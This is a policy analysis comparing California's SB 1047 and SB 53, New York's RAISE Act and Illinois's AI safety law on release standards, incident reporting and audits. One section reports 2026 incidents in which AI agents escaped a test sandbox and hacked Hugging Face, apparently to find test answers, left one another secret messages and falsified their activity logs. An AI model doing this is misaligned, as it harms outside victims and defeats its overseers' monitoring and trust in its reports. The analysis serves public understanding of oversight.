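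In its final form, the ban prohibits use or release "if there is an unreasonable risk" and does not mention reasonable care. In principle, a developer could have taken every sensible precaution, misjudged the model and still broken the law. The four factors would not have directly settled such a case, since they concern the developer's care and not the size of the risk. The supporters' summary defines an unreasonable risk as one that a reasonable person would not find reasonable, which is close to circular. A court would probably have used much the same evidence to judge both care and risk, including the test results and the safeguards. But the bill did not specify how likely a catastrophe had to be before a release became illegal.

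### Measurement without a standard

Under the federal agreements, government staff measured some of the abilities of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 themselves, but nothing in the announced terms would oblige a company to delay or cancel a release because of a test result. SB 1047 would have set a legal standard for release, but it did not require any state official to run the model. The evidence for applying the standard would have come largely from the developer's own tests.

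Under the voluntary federal agreements, a tester could report that a model was unusually good at hacking, and the company could still release it unchanged. SB 1047 would have made developers legally responsible for the decision to release, but they would also have designed the tests behind that decision and had a commercial interest in the outcome. The bill's duty to keep records that would let others replicate the tests offered some protection, because a developer that chose easy tests would have left evidence of it.

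The bill also covered more of a model's life cycle. It addressed both the theft of weights during training and how employees use a model before launch. Federal testing can reveal what a nearly finished model can do, but it does little to prevent such theft or control internal use.

Two years later, the federal government still had no general legal standard for release. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (2026) describes the White House commitments of that September as a self-regulatory framework focused on independent audits and "robust internal controls".

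### The objection that nobody could measure the risk

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August 2024 to oppose the bill. She argued that the science of AI safety was still in its infancy. Developers had no standardized evaluations to confirm with confidence that a system could cause a critical harm, so she considered it premature to base legal liability on such tests (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). A group of members of Congress made a similar point in a later letter and also criticised the bill for concentrating on the most extreme harms and neglecting immediate problems such as deepfakes and disinformation (San Francisco Chronicle, 2024).

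The federal tests later that year supported Lofgren's account of the science. UK AISI could not determine the upper limit of o1's hacking skills, and the published biology tests covered ordinary laboratory research but not weapons. A company could hardly be certain its release was lawful if government specialists with early access could not say how much harm a model might enable.

Supporters replied that the bill did not require certainty. *Setting the Record Straight*, a response to the House Democrats, says that developers had only to take reasonable care in testing their models and reasonable precautions before release, and that many leading companies had already agreed to do both in the White House commitments. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* argues that under tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, everyone already has to take reasonable care or risk paying damages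 for foreseeable harm. On this view, SB 1047 made an existing duty clearer.

thezvi also asked what developers would prefer. The government could prescribe the tests and precautions, or run tests of its own. Alternatively, the law could impose strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Reasonable care is vaguer than either, and judges and juries decide what it means in each case with the help of experts. But it can adapt as testing improves, without a new statute each time.

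The reply is convincing on the duties to test and to add safeguards. A developer can use the best methods available at the time, record what it did and defend that record later. If those methods are poor, a court should expect the developer to have discovered less.

The comparison with negligence law is less convincing for the release ban. A negligence case usually follows an injury, so the court can examine what went wrong. The ban would have required developers to make a similar judgement before any catastrophe had happened, and the first to face it would have had no earlier cases under the statute to consult. The August amendments reduced developers' legal risk by reserving the largest penalties for actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Even so, a cautious company might have delayed a useful model because its lawyers could not tell how much risk the law allowed, while a bolder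 one released something similar.

This uncertainty remains after the veto. Companies still use imperfect tests to decide whether to release a model, and an injured person can still sue a careless developer. SB 1047 would also have required developers to record their methods and findings before release, when they did not yet know how the decision would turn out.

### What survived in SB 53

In his veto message, Newsom wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", but that the solution should be based on empirical analysis of AI systems and their capabilities. He then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report shaped SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) calls the bill narrower and "light-touch", with a reliance on transparency. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure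 and Transparency Practices* (2025) also describes it as a step back from direct mandates on how companies operate.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. The law has no threshold for training cost, so falling computing prices cannot exempt a model as they could have under SB 1047. The table compares the two sets of duties.

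| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Written plan | A protocol, in place before training and specific enough for an outsider to check | A published framework that describes the company's approach to ten subjects |
| Shutdown | Ability to stop training and all copies the developer controls | No duty |
| Test records | Enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure | Public summaries of risk assessments and their results |
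| Safeguards | Reasonable care to put appropriate ones in place | A description of the company's approach, which it must then follow |
| Internal use | Assessment and safeguards first, and a ban if the risk is unreasonable | Regular confidential summaries of risk assessments to a state office |
| Public release | A ban if the risk is unreasonable | A transparency report no later than the release |

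Earlier drafts of SB 53 kept more of SB 1047. The July 2025 version required companies to describe how far outsiders could reproduce their risk assessments. Under that draft, a company could still have released a model despite a catastrophic risk, but it would have had to publish its reasons. The committee wanted companies to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but noted that the bill, unlike SB 1047, would not require them to have that ability. The framework and transparency duties in the final law include none of these provisions.

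The July draft of SB 53 required companies to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from models that they used internally, but by September legislators had removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Under the final law, a large frontier developer sends summaries of the assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. Its framework must also cover the risk that a model evades the company's own oversight. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) links this provision to growing concern about AI systems that evade safety controls. SB 53 therefore addresses the danger a model can pose before launch, but it requires the company to report that danger where SB 1047 would have prohibited the use.

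The largest change is that SB 53 sets no standard for the quality of a company's plan. The legislature found that safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care", but it did not include that standard in their duties. A company breaks the law if it fails to follow its framework, but not merely because the framework covers the required subjects with weak safeguards. This gives a company some reason to make vague promises, since they are easier to keep. SB 1047 guarded against that by requiring a protocol that outsiders could check and by letting a court consider how good it was.

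SB 53 relies more on public criticism. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) credits the law with letting independent experts criticise companies' practices, but objects that it provides no systematic way to verify compliance. The advocacy group expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough".

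*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. This is a good argument against writing particular tests into a statute, but it has less force against SB 1047, which let each developer choose its own tests and safeguards.

Another argument for SB 53 is that it helps gather evidence. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that the law relies on companies to design their own risk management because they hold much of the technical expertise. Companies must disclose the evidence behind their practices, and government bodies gain power to check their claims. The researchers call the law a critical first step but say California needs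 to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Ten months after the law took effect, they still listed the level of detail in companies' frameworks among the choices facing the state. For now, a company has considerable freedom to decide how much its framework commits it to do before a release.

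## Signed compliance statements and incident reports

SB 1047 let developers write their own protocols and run their own tests, so California's Attorney General would have depended on developers to learn whether they were complying and whether anything had gone wrong. The bill required them to submit regular compliance statements signed by a senior executive and to report certain dangerous incidents within 72 hours.

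### What an executive had to sign

The version of SB 1047 that the California Legislature passed required the chief technology officer or a more senior corporate officer to sign the statement of compliance. The first statement was due within 30 days of a model's release, or of its first use for anything other than training, reasonable evaluation or compliance with the law. A company that used an unreleased model internally for other work might therefore have had to file a statement before the public knew the model existed. Further statements were due every year while the model, or any derivative the developer controlled, remained in use or available.

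The first statement was due after release, so it was not an application for permission. The Attorney General could have learned as late as a month after a launch how the company justified it.

Each statement had to contain at least:

- an assessment of the critical harms the model might reasonably cause or materially enable, with the outcome of the developer's assessment before release;
- an assessment of the risk that following the safety protocol would not be enough to prevent those harms;
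- a description of how the signing officer had verified compliance, including the materials the officer reviewed, the tests that supported the statement, and contact details for any third parties the developer relied on to validate compliance.

The second item is unusual because it would have required a company to put in writing how its own safety plan might fail. The third would have made it risky for an executive to sign without checking first, because an investigator could have asked for the listed materials and called the outside experts.

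A federal test could have supported only part of a compliance statement. OpenAI, for example, could have described the US AISI's tests of o1 as one of its evaluations. But the institute measured the model's abilities and disclaimed any judgement on whether it was safe to release. The signing officer would have needed other evidence that the company had protected the model's weights, could shut the model down and had followed its protocol.

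The Attorney General could have sued over a false or missing statement, but the bill tied its largest fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. It set no specific fine for a careless statement that led to neither. In such a case, the state would probably have asked a court to order the company to correct it.

### The earlier certificate of safety

Under the March 2024 version of the bill, some developers had to certify much more. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of that version, describes a "positive safety determination". A developer could make one only if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. It had to allow a safety margin and consider what others might do to the model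 after training.

A developer that reached this conclusion before training had to certify it under penalty of perjury and send the certification, with its reasons, to the Frontier Model Division, a new state body. A developer that could not reach it had to adopt safeguards and test the model after training. If it still could not rule out hazardous capabilities, it had to certify its compliance every year in a statement signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior.

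Perjury involves knowingly making a false sworn statement, so an honest mistake would not have been a crime. The March version also excused a good-faith error if the developer reported it within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it complied. Even so, someone at the company would have had to swear to a model's limits before the model existed.

The California Chamber of Commerce complained about this catch-22, and the Assembly committee responded by removing the exemption based on predictions. The final bill also had no perjury clause and relied on civil actions. In March, a developer could avoid most of the safety duties by certifying that a model was harmless. The signed statement in the final bill had to describe the dangers that remained, and it did not exempt the developer from any duties.

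In earlier versions of the bill, the Frontier Model Division would have reviewed the annual certificates, advised the Attorney General on possible violations and published anonymised incident reports. The final bill instead sent statements and incident reports straight to the Attorney General. This gave the information to the official who could sue, but a law office would probably have needed outside help to judge a technical account of a model's risks. The final reporting clause also did not require anyone to publish information about incidents.

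### The four types of incident

SB 1047 defined an AI safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" by means of any of the following:

- a model autonomously doing something other than what a user requested;
- theft, malicious use, accidental release, unauthorised access to or escape of a model's weights;
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, including limits on modifying the model;
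- unauthorised use of a model to cause or materially enable critical harm.

An incident could have been reportable even if nobody was hurt. For example, the theft of a model's weights would probably have been enough if the model could help someone make a pathogen. The list is very broad on its own, but the opening condition would have excluded trivial cases, such as a chatbot adding an unrequested joke to an email.

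The incident-reporting requirement would have been harder to apply to borderline events. A developer would have had to decide whether an event had raised the chance of a very rare catastrophe, but the bill did not specify how large an increase counted or how to show it. A cautious company might have filed dozens of reports, while one worried about publicity could have concluded that no increase had been demonstrated.

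The 72 hours began when the developer learned of the incident, or when it learned facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one had occurred. Suppose engineers find strong signs on Monday morning that someone has copied a model's weights, and a forensic team confirms it on Friday morning. The report would be due on Thursday morning if the 72 hours ran from the signs, and on the following Monday morning if they ran from the confirmation.

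The bill did not specify which starting point applied. A court would probably have chosen the earlier one, because otherwise a developer could have delayed its report by investigating slowly. But both starting points depended on what the developer knew, so a developer with poor monitoring might have had nothing to report.

### What the federal agreements are known to require

NIST's announcement of the 2024 agreements mentions neither signed compliance statements nor incident reports. The memorandums are unpublished, so the public does not know whether they contain such terms. Testers with access to a model might discover a problem, but their access does not oblige the company to report incidents to the government.

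OpenAI and Anthropic's 2023 promise to share information about risks with governments was also voluntary, whereas SB 1047 would have made reporting a legal duty with a deadline.

### Slower reports in California, faster ones in New York

SB 53 dropped the signed statement of compliance, so no executive has to vouch personally for a developer's compliance. The enacted law instead forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also forbids large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. A large developer that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

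The law kept incident reports and narrowed them. A "critical safety incident" under SB 53 means one of four things:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or removal of a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

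Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will, in a single incident, contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. Deception is the only reportable incident that does not require harm, and it does not count if it happens during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". SB 1047 treated the theft of dangerous weights as a warning, but SB 53 makes it reportable only after someone is hurt or a catastrophe follows.

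Developers have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. An earlier draft, described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, put the Attorney General in charge of the reporting system. Under the final law, the Attorney General still brings any case against a developer that fails to report.

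New York's RAISE Act, signed in its final version by Governor Hochul on 27 March 2026, covers the same types of incident but sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls this a marked departure from California's rule. The act also sets a 24-hour deadline for imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Wikipedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

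| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is actual harm necessary? | No, if the risk of critical harm demonstrably rises | Yes, except for some deception by models | Yes, except for some deception by models |
| Usual deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Usual recipient | Attorney General | Cal OES | Office in the Department of Financial Services |

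When a reporting deadline starts running can matter as much as its length. In *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, Berman and Oberfield (December 2025) described New York's 72 hours as starting when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. Under that wording, the 72 hours may not have started for a company that has strong evidence but has not finished its inquiry. SB 1047's reasonable-belief test would have given that company less room to wait.

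A quick report is most useful when officials can still act, for example by warning the likely targets of a stolen model, but a later report is usually more accurate. Both newer laws address this tradeoff partly by setting a separate deadline for emergencies, and California also lets a developer amend its first report. If both reporting periods start at the same time, a developer covered by both laws will have to tell New York about an incident 12 days before California's ordinary deadline. SB 53 also lets a developer meet its reporting duty by complying with a comparable federal rule, if Cal OES has designated one.

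According to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the reporting form need only cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. California requires the same four items. Members of the public can also submit reports in both states.

Very little of this reaches the public. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, and Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes a similar exemption in New York. SB 1047 expressly exempted safety protocols and audit reports but not incident reports, which general exemptions in the public-records law might still have protected. From 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed.

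### The breaches of 2026

An incident in the summer of 2026 seriously tested California's reporting rules. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills internally, with the usual safety filters switched off, when AI agents escaped the isolated test environment. They broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software, apparently to find the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its models' role some days later.

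SB 53 had been in force for six months, but California did not treat the attack as reportable. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. No deaths or injuries were reported. KQED also points to the law's exclusion for evaluations.

That exclusion covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing hacking. According to Mission Local, an independent report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their own activity logs. This looks much like deception to subvert monitoring. The state could still have concluded that the behaviour did not demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe, but it would have had to judge the size of the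 risk, because the evaluation exclusion alone does not settle the question.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. KQED's account of that statement includes no agency names or date, so it is unclear whether CAISI, OpenAI's partner under the testing agreement, was among those authorities.

Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He is probably right, assuming the models exceeded the bill's size and cost thresholds. Agents acted outside their instructions and the controls meant to contain them failed, which fits two of the four types of incident. The bill had no exception for evaluations and did not require an injury. OpenAI could have argued that a break-in at one software company fell far short of $500 million in damage, or that the episode revealed a risk without increasing it. But hundreds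 of capable hacking agents operating unsupervised on the internet fairly clearly increase risk while they remain there.

The deadline would have been harder to settle. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company ignored or missed signs of the escape in the preceding weeks. Under SB 1047, a court might have had to decide whether those signs were enough for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. If they were, the 72 hours could have run out before the attack on Hugging Face began.

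The public would not necessarily have learned anything sooner from an earlier report to the Attorney General, and the victim went public on its own. Mandatory reports matter more when victims stay silent or do not know who attacked them. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed May incident in which agents hijacked a German website. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover this incident either, nor other cases in which Anthropic and Meta models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. If the May incident had met SB 1047's test and OpenAI had recognised it, the Attorney General could have started asking questions well before July.

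Instead, the public relied on what companies chose to disclose, on journalists, and on investigators working within limits OpenAI had set. The METR report, written with the research group Redwood Research, covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident.

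The state learned more by opening an investigation. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that the investigation began in September and that an investigative subpoena followed by early October. According to the complaint, OpenAI then told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) reports the state's claim that the company had disclosed only 28 of them. These are one side's allegations, but they suggest that the public knew about only a minority of the incidents.

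A full report on each of the 80 may be unnecessary, because some may have been minor and an office that receives many reports of small failures could overlook a serious one. A Cal OES spokesperson also told Mission Local that the law was not meant to capture every security failure at an AI company. But these reasons do not easily justify a threshold that excludes a multi-day attack on another company. A state could ask for prompt reports when a model breaks into someone else's systems, and for periodic totals of lesser escapes.

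OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California in August to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". In November, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues concluded that the state would need to ensure that the government received enough information on serious incidents, and that it still had to decide, among other things, how to sort that information.

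## Independent audits and government tests

Developers write their own compliance statements and incident reports, so these can leave out anything the developers miss or prefer not to mention. From 2026, SB 1047 would also have required an annual third-party audit. This audit would have differed from the tests that the US AISI ran under its voluntary agreements.

A test measures what a model can do, while an audit checks whether a company met its obligations. Suppose a developer's safety protocol requires a set of hacking tests before every release, and a delay if the model solves more than half of them. Government testers might find the new model mediocre at hacking, but an auditor could still find that the company skipped its own tests to meet a launch date. Another developer might follow its protocol fully, offer its model only to vetted customers and pass its audit, even though government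 testers find the model extremely good at breaking into computers.

OpenAI's breaches in the summer of 2026 illustrate the difference. The weakness was in the isolated environment that should have contained the models. Another test of hacking skill would not have exposed it, but an auditor who examined how the company ran its tests might have.

### The audit clause in SB 1047

The bill that the California Legislature passed would have required the developer of a covered model to hire a third-party auditor every year from 1 January 2026. The auditor would have checked compliance with section 22603, which contained most of the developer's safety duties, from cybersecurity before training to incident reports after launch. The developer would have chosen the auditor and presumably paid for the audit.

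The developer had to let the auditor see unredacted material wherever the work required it. The auditor then had to write a report containing:

- a detailed assessment of the steps the developer had taken to comply;
- any failures to comply, with any recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it had put senior staff in charge of compliance and given them enough authority;
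- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The developer had to publish the report and send a copy to the Attorney General. It could redact both copies only on the limited grounds allowed for its safety protocol, and the Attorney General could again ask for the full version.

An auditor could not have blocked a release or fined anyone. But a finding that a company had ignored its own protocol would have been useful evidence in court, because one of the four factors for judging reasonable care was how faithfully the company followed that protocol.

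Auditors could have checked fairly easily whether a protocol existed before training began and whether the developer published it. Other duties called for judgement, such as taking reasonable care over safeguards and not releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The bill did not require auditors to run the model themselves, so they would have relied heavily on the developer's test records.

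Federal tests could have helped the auditor. If the US AISI had found a model strong at hacking but the developer's records described it as weak, the auditor would have had good reason to look harder at the developer's tests.

Under SB 1047, audits were to begin in January 2026, but California's Government Operations Agency had until 1 January 2027 to issue binding rules for them. The rules had to be consistent with federal guidance and were meant to ensure the integrity, independence, efficiency and effectiveness of audits. Until the agency issued them, auditors had only to follow "best practices for auditors". The bill called for an independent audit but did not define independence, so in the first year a company might have hired a firm that also sold it consulting services. The agency could have issued the rules sooner, but they needed approval from a new Board of Frontier Models, whose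 members were not due to take their seats until January 2026.

The clause also shows signs of hasty drafting. It required auditors to follow rules issued under a subdivision on computing thresholds, but the audit rules were in the next subdivision. The provision on fines for auditors cited the paragraph on publishing the report instead of the one that banned knowing misrepresentations. A court would probably have applied the clause as intended despite both mistakes. A separate provision already covered auditors who broke the rules intentionally or recklessly, whose fines could have reached $10 million in total for related violations.

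### Auditing without a profession

Critics of mandatory AI audits objected that AI safety, unlike financial accounting, had no established profession of auditors and no detailed rules for them to check companies against. They made this argument most fully in debates on later bills, but it applied at least as well to SB 1047, whose audits would have begun only 15 months after the governor's decision.

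When Newsom's expert group asked for comments on its draft report in March 2025, respondents said that the field of outside evaluators was immature, that evaluation standards were lacking and that access to models was difficult to get. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted these concerns in its July 2025 analysis of SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce made a similar argument against AB 1405, a bill to register AI auditors. According to Citizen Portal, a site that covers public meetings, the Chamber's witness, Laura Bennett, called the bill "premature" and warned that a registry without clear standards would lead to audits of questionable quality.

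The Assembly committee replied that the public should not expect developers to assess themselves honestly without outside oversight, any more than a teacher would let students grade their own exams. It also argued that a legal duty can help create the missing profession. Firms have little reason to train AI auditors while nobody has to hire them, and the committee thought government should encourage markets that serve the public when economic forces do not. It proposed giving this market more than four years to develop.

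The committee also relied on the expert group's final report, which praised outside assessment for its scale, diversity and independence. Some of these strengths apply to testing but not to auditing. Thousands of people may be willing to probe a public model for flaws, as the report observed, but a company will not let that many inspect its security arrangements and internal records.

At the hearing on AB 1405, the head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, compared AI audits with audited financial statements, which businesses could not do without. The comparison supports the idea of an outside check, but accountants can settle many disagreements about a company by consulting the accounting rules, while AI auditors in 2026 had no such rules for deciding whether a safeguard was "appropriate".

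The objection is therefore weak against the routine checks, which do not need a mature science of AI risk, but much stronger against asking auditors to judge whether a release posed an unreasonable risk.

### Dropped from SB 53

SB 53 had no audit requirement until July 2025, when its author agreed to the Assembly committee's amendment, which would have required annual audits of large developers from 2030. These audits were narrower than SB 1047's, because the auditor would mainly have checked whether the developer followed its own safety protocol. The auditor would also have had to consider whether the protocol was clear enough to support meaningful conclusions about the company's practices, which would have made vague promises riskier. The developer would have sent a summary to the Attorney General within 30 days, for use in an annual public report.

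Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described the audits as a way to check whether large developers were keeping their safety promises. The audit provision was in the bill for less than two months. Amendments on 5 September removed it and several other provisions "to address opposition concerns", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

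It is unclear who asked for the change. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reports that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics took part in the talks, but Wiener's staff would not say who was responsible for particular edits. Despite the concession, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still opposed the amended bill unless legislators changed it further, according to their letter reproduced in the Assembly floor analysis.

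The law as enacted requires a large developer to describe its approach to using outside assessors and to summarise how much they were involved in assessing each new model. The developer can apparently comply by disclosing that no outside assessor took part.

Similarly, the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature had passed by mid-2025 included independent audits, but the final law omitted them, as MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes.

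### Annual audits in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law's audit requirement as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. The requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets several audit requirements that SB 1047 left to later regulations. Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

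Auditors can see all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. The developer may require them to read sensitive documents on its premises and may forbid them to take notes or keep copies. These limits make leaks less likely, but an auditor without notes may struggle to defend a critical finding if the developer disputes it.

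The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls, much as under SB 1047. It must also describe the audit's methods, name the people who worked on it and disclose their conflicts of interest. With this information, outsiders can judge the audit's quality as well as the developer's conduct. The developer must publish the report, with redactions and a high-level summary, within 30 days of receiving it.

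The Illinois audit covers less than SB 1047's would have. It checks compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks and transparency, which, like SB 53, mostly requires a company to describe its approach and then follow it. Incident reporting falls under a separate section, so an auditor would examine it only indirectly, through the framework's commitments on handling incidents. A company could get a clean audit by following a modest framework.

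Auditors can compare a company's conduct with its written framework without settling how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. This narrower task is better suited to a young profession, and auditors have about 18 months from the law's signing to prepare. But the framework and audit requirements take effect on the same day, so the first auditors may have only a short record to examine.

### California decides who may audit

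On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing. They cover auditors' qualifications and conduct, which was the part missing in 2024. Neither bill requires a frontier developer to undergo an audit.

SB 813 directs the Government Operations Agency to develop criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider each auditor's technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. Auditors may accept payment at reasonable market rates, but not on terms that depend on their conclusions. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an auditor, for example over misleading reports or poor cybersecurity.

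An earlier version would have created a state commission to write minimum compliance standards and more demanding "advanced safety standards", according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law instead has the agency consider existing standards and consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

SB 813 gives developers a reason to volunteer for audits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though it does not decide the case. SB 1047 gave similar weight to a developer's safety protocol.

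AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the registry must open by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer or conduct the audits the law covers without registering. Auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version of the bill also banned them from accepting one for 12 months afterwards, which would have done more to stop an auditor from going easy on a future employer. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the rules.

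California will therefore supervise auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire them, while Illinois will require audits without registering the auditors. A developer that needs an Illinois audit might naturally choose a firm that meets California's criteria. Under SB 813, the agency should also accept work done for substantially similar requirements where practicable, so one audit could serve both purposes. But the Illinois audits start a year before California's registry has to open, the same awkward sequence as in SB 1047.

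### Voluntary auditors and inside evaluators

By the autumn of 2026, the federal government was also asking for audits, again without legally requiring them. The September accord between the White House and six AI companies sets out four layers of control. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists them as internal controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to oversee the whole system.

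The accord addresses how companies govern themselves, a gap in the federal testing agreements, which concern access to models. Its signatories include Meta and Nvidia, which are not among the five developers with announced CAISI testing agreements, but not Microsoft, which has one.

The original accord had no deadlines. In early December, the White House announced that each company would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The companies are to form their internal safety teams by the same date and put minimum internal standards for technical controls in place by 31 January 2027, so they may hire their auditors a month before those standards exist. They have no deadline for finishing the audits, and the commitments remain voluntary. Illinois can accept a federal rule in place of its own law only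 if that rule requires equivalent independent audits, so the accord would probably not qualify.

Some companies had already given outsiders considerable access. In February and March 2026, METR assessed the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might intentionally cause harm. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company provided access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text a model generates while working towards an answer). METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared in the public report, but METR says they had no editorial control and that, except where noted, the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions.

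METR has also reviewed a company's reasoning, in this case Anthropic's February 2026 argument about catastrophic risk from models that automate research and development. METR saw a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version, and it received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public document along the lines discussed in the updated review. This work falls between a test and an audit because METR assessed whether the company's evidence supports its conclusion about risk, which a hacking score or a compliance checklist cannot establish.

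Anthropic went further in October 2026, when it gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Its statement, *An update on independent evaluators*, compares the METR staff to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

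An evaluator who is inside a company for months can notice problems that an annual auditor or a short federal test would miss. But the company can presumably end the arrangement, and the evaluator may depend on it for resources. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 worth of model access that OpenAI provided free. The model came from the same family as one involved in the attack. An investigation of that size is hard to run without help from the company being investigated, though the free access does not show that METR's findings were biased.

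### Who chooses, who sees and who redacts

| Arrangement | Who chooses the outsider | What the outsider may see | Who may redact the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer | Unredacted material, as needed | The developer, on limited grounds |
| Illinois, from 2028 | The developer, subject to independence rules | All material reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | The developer, on limited grounds |
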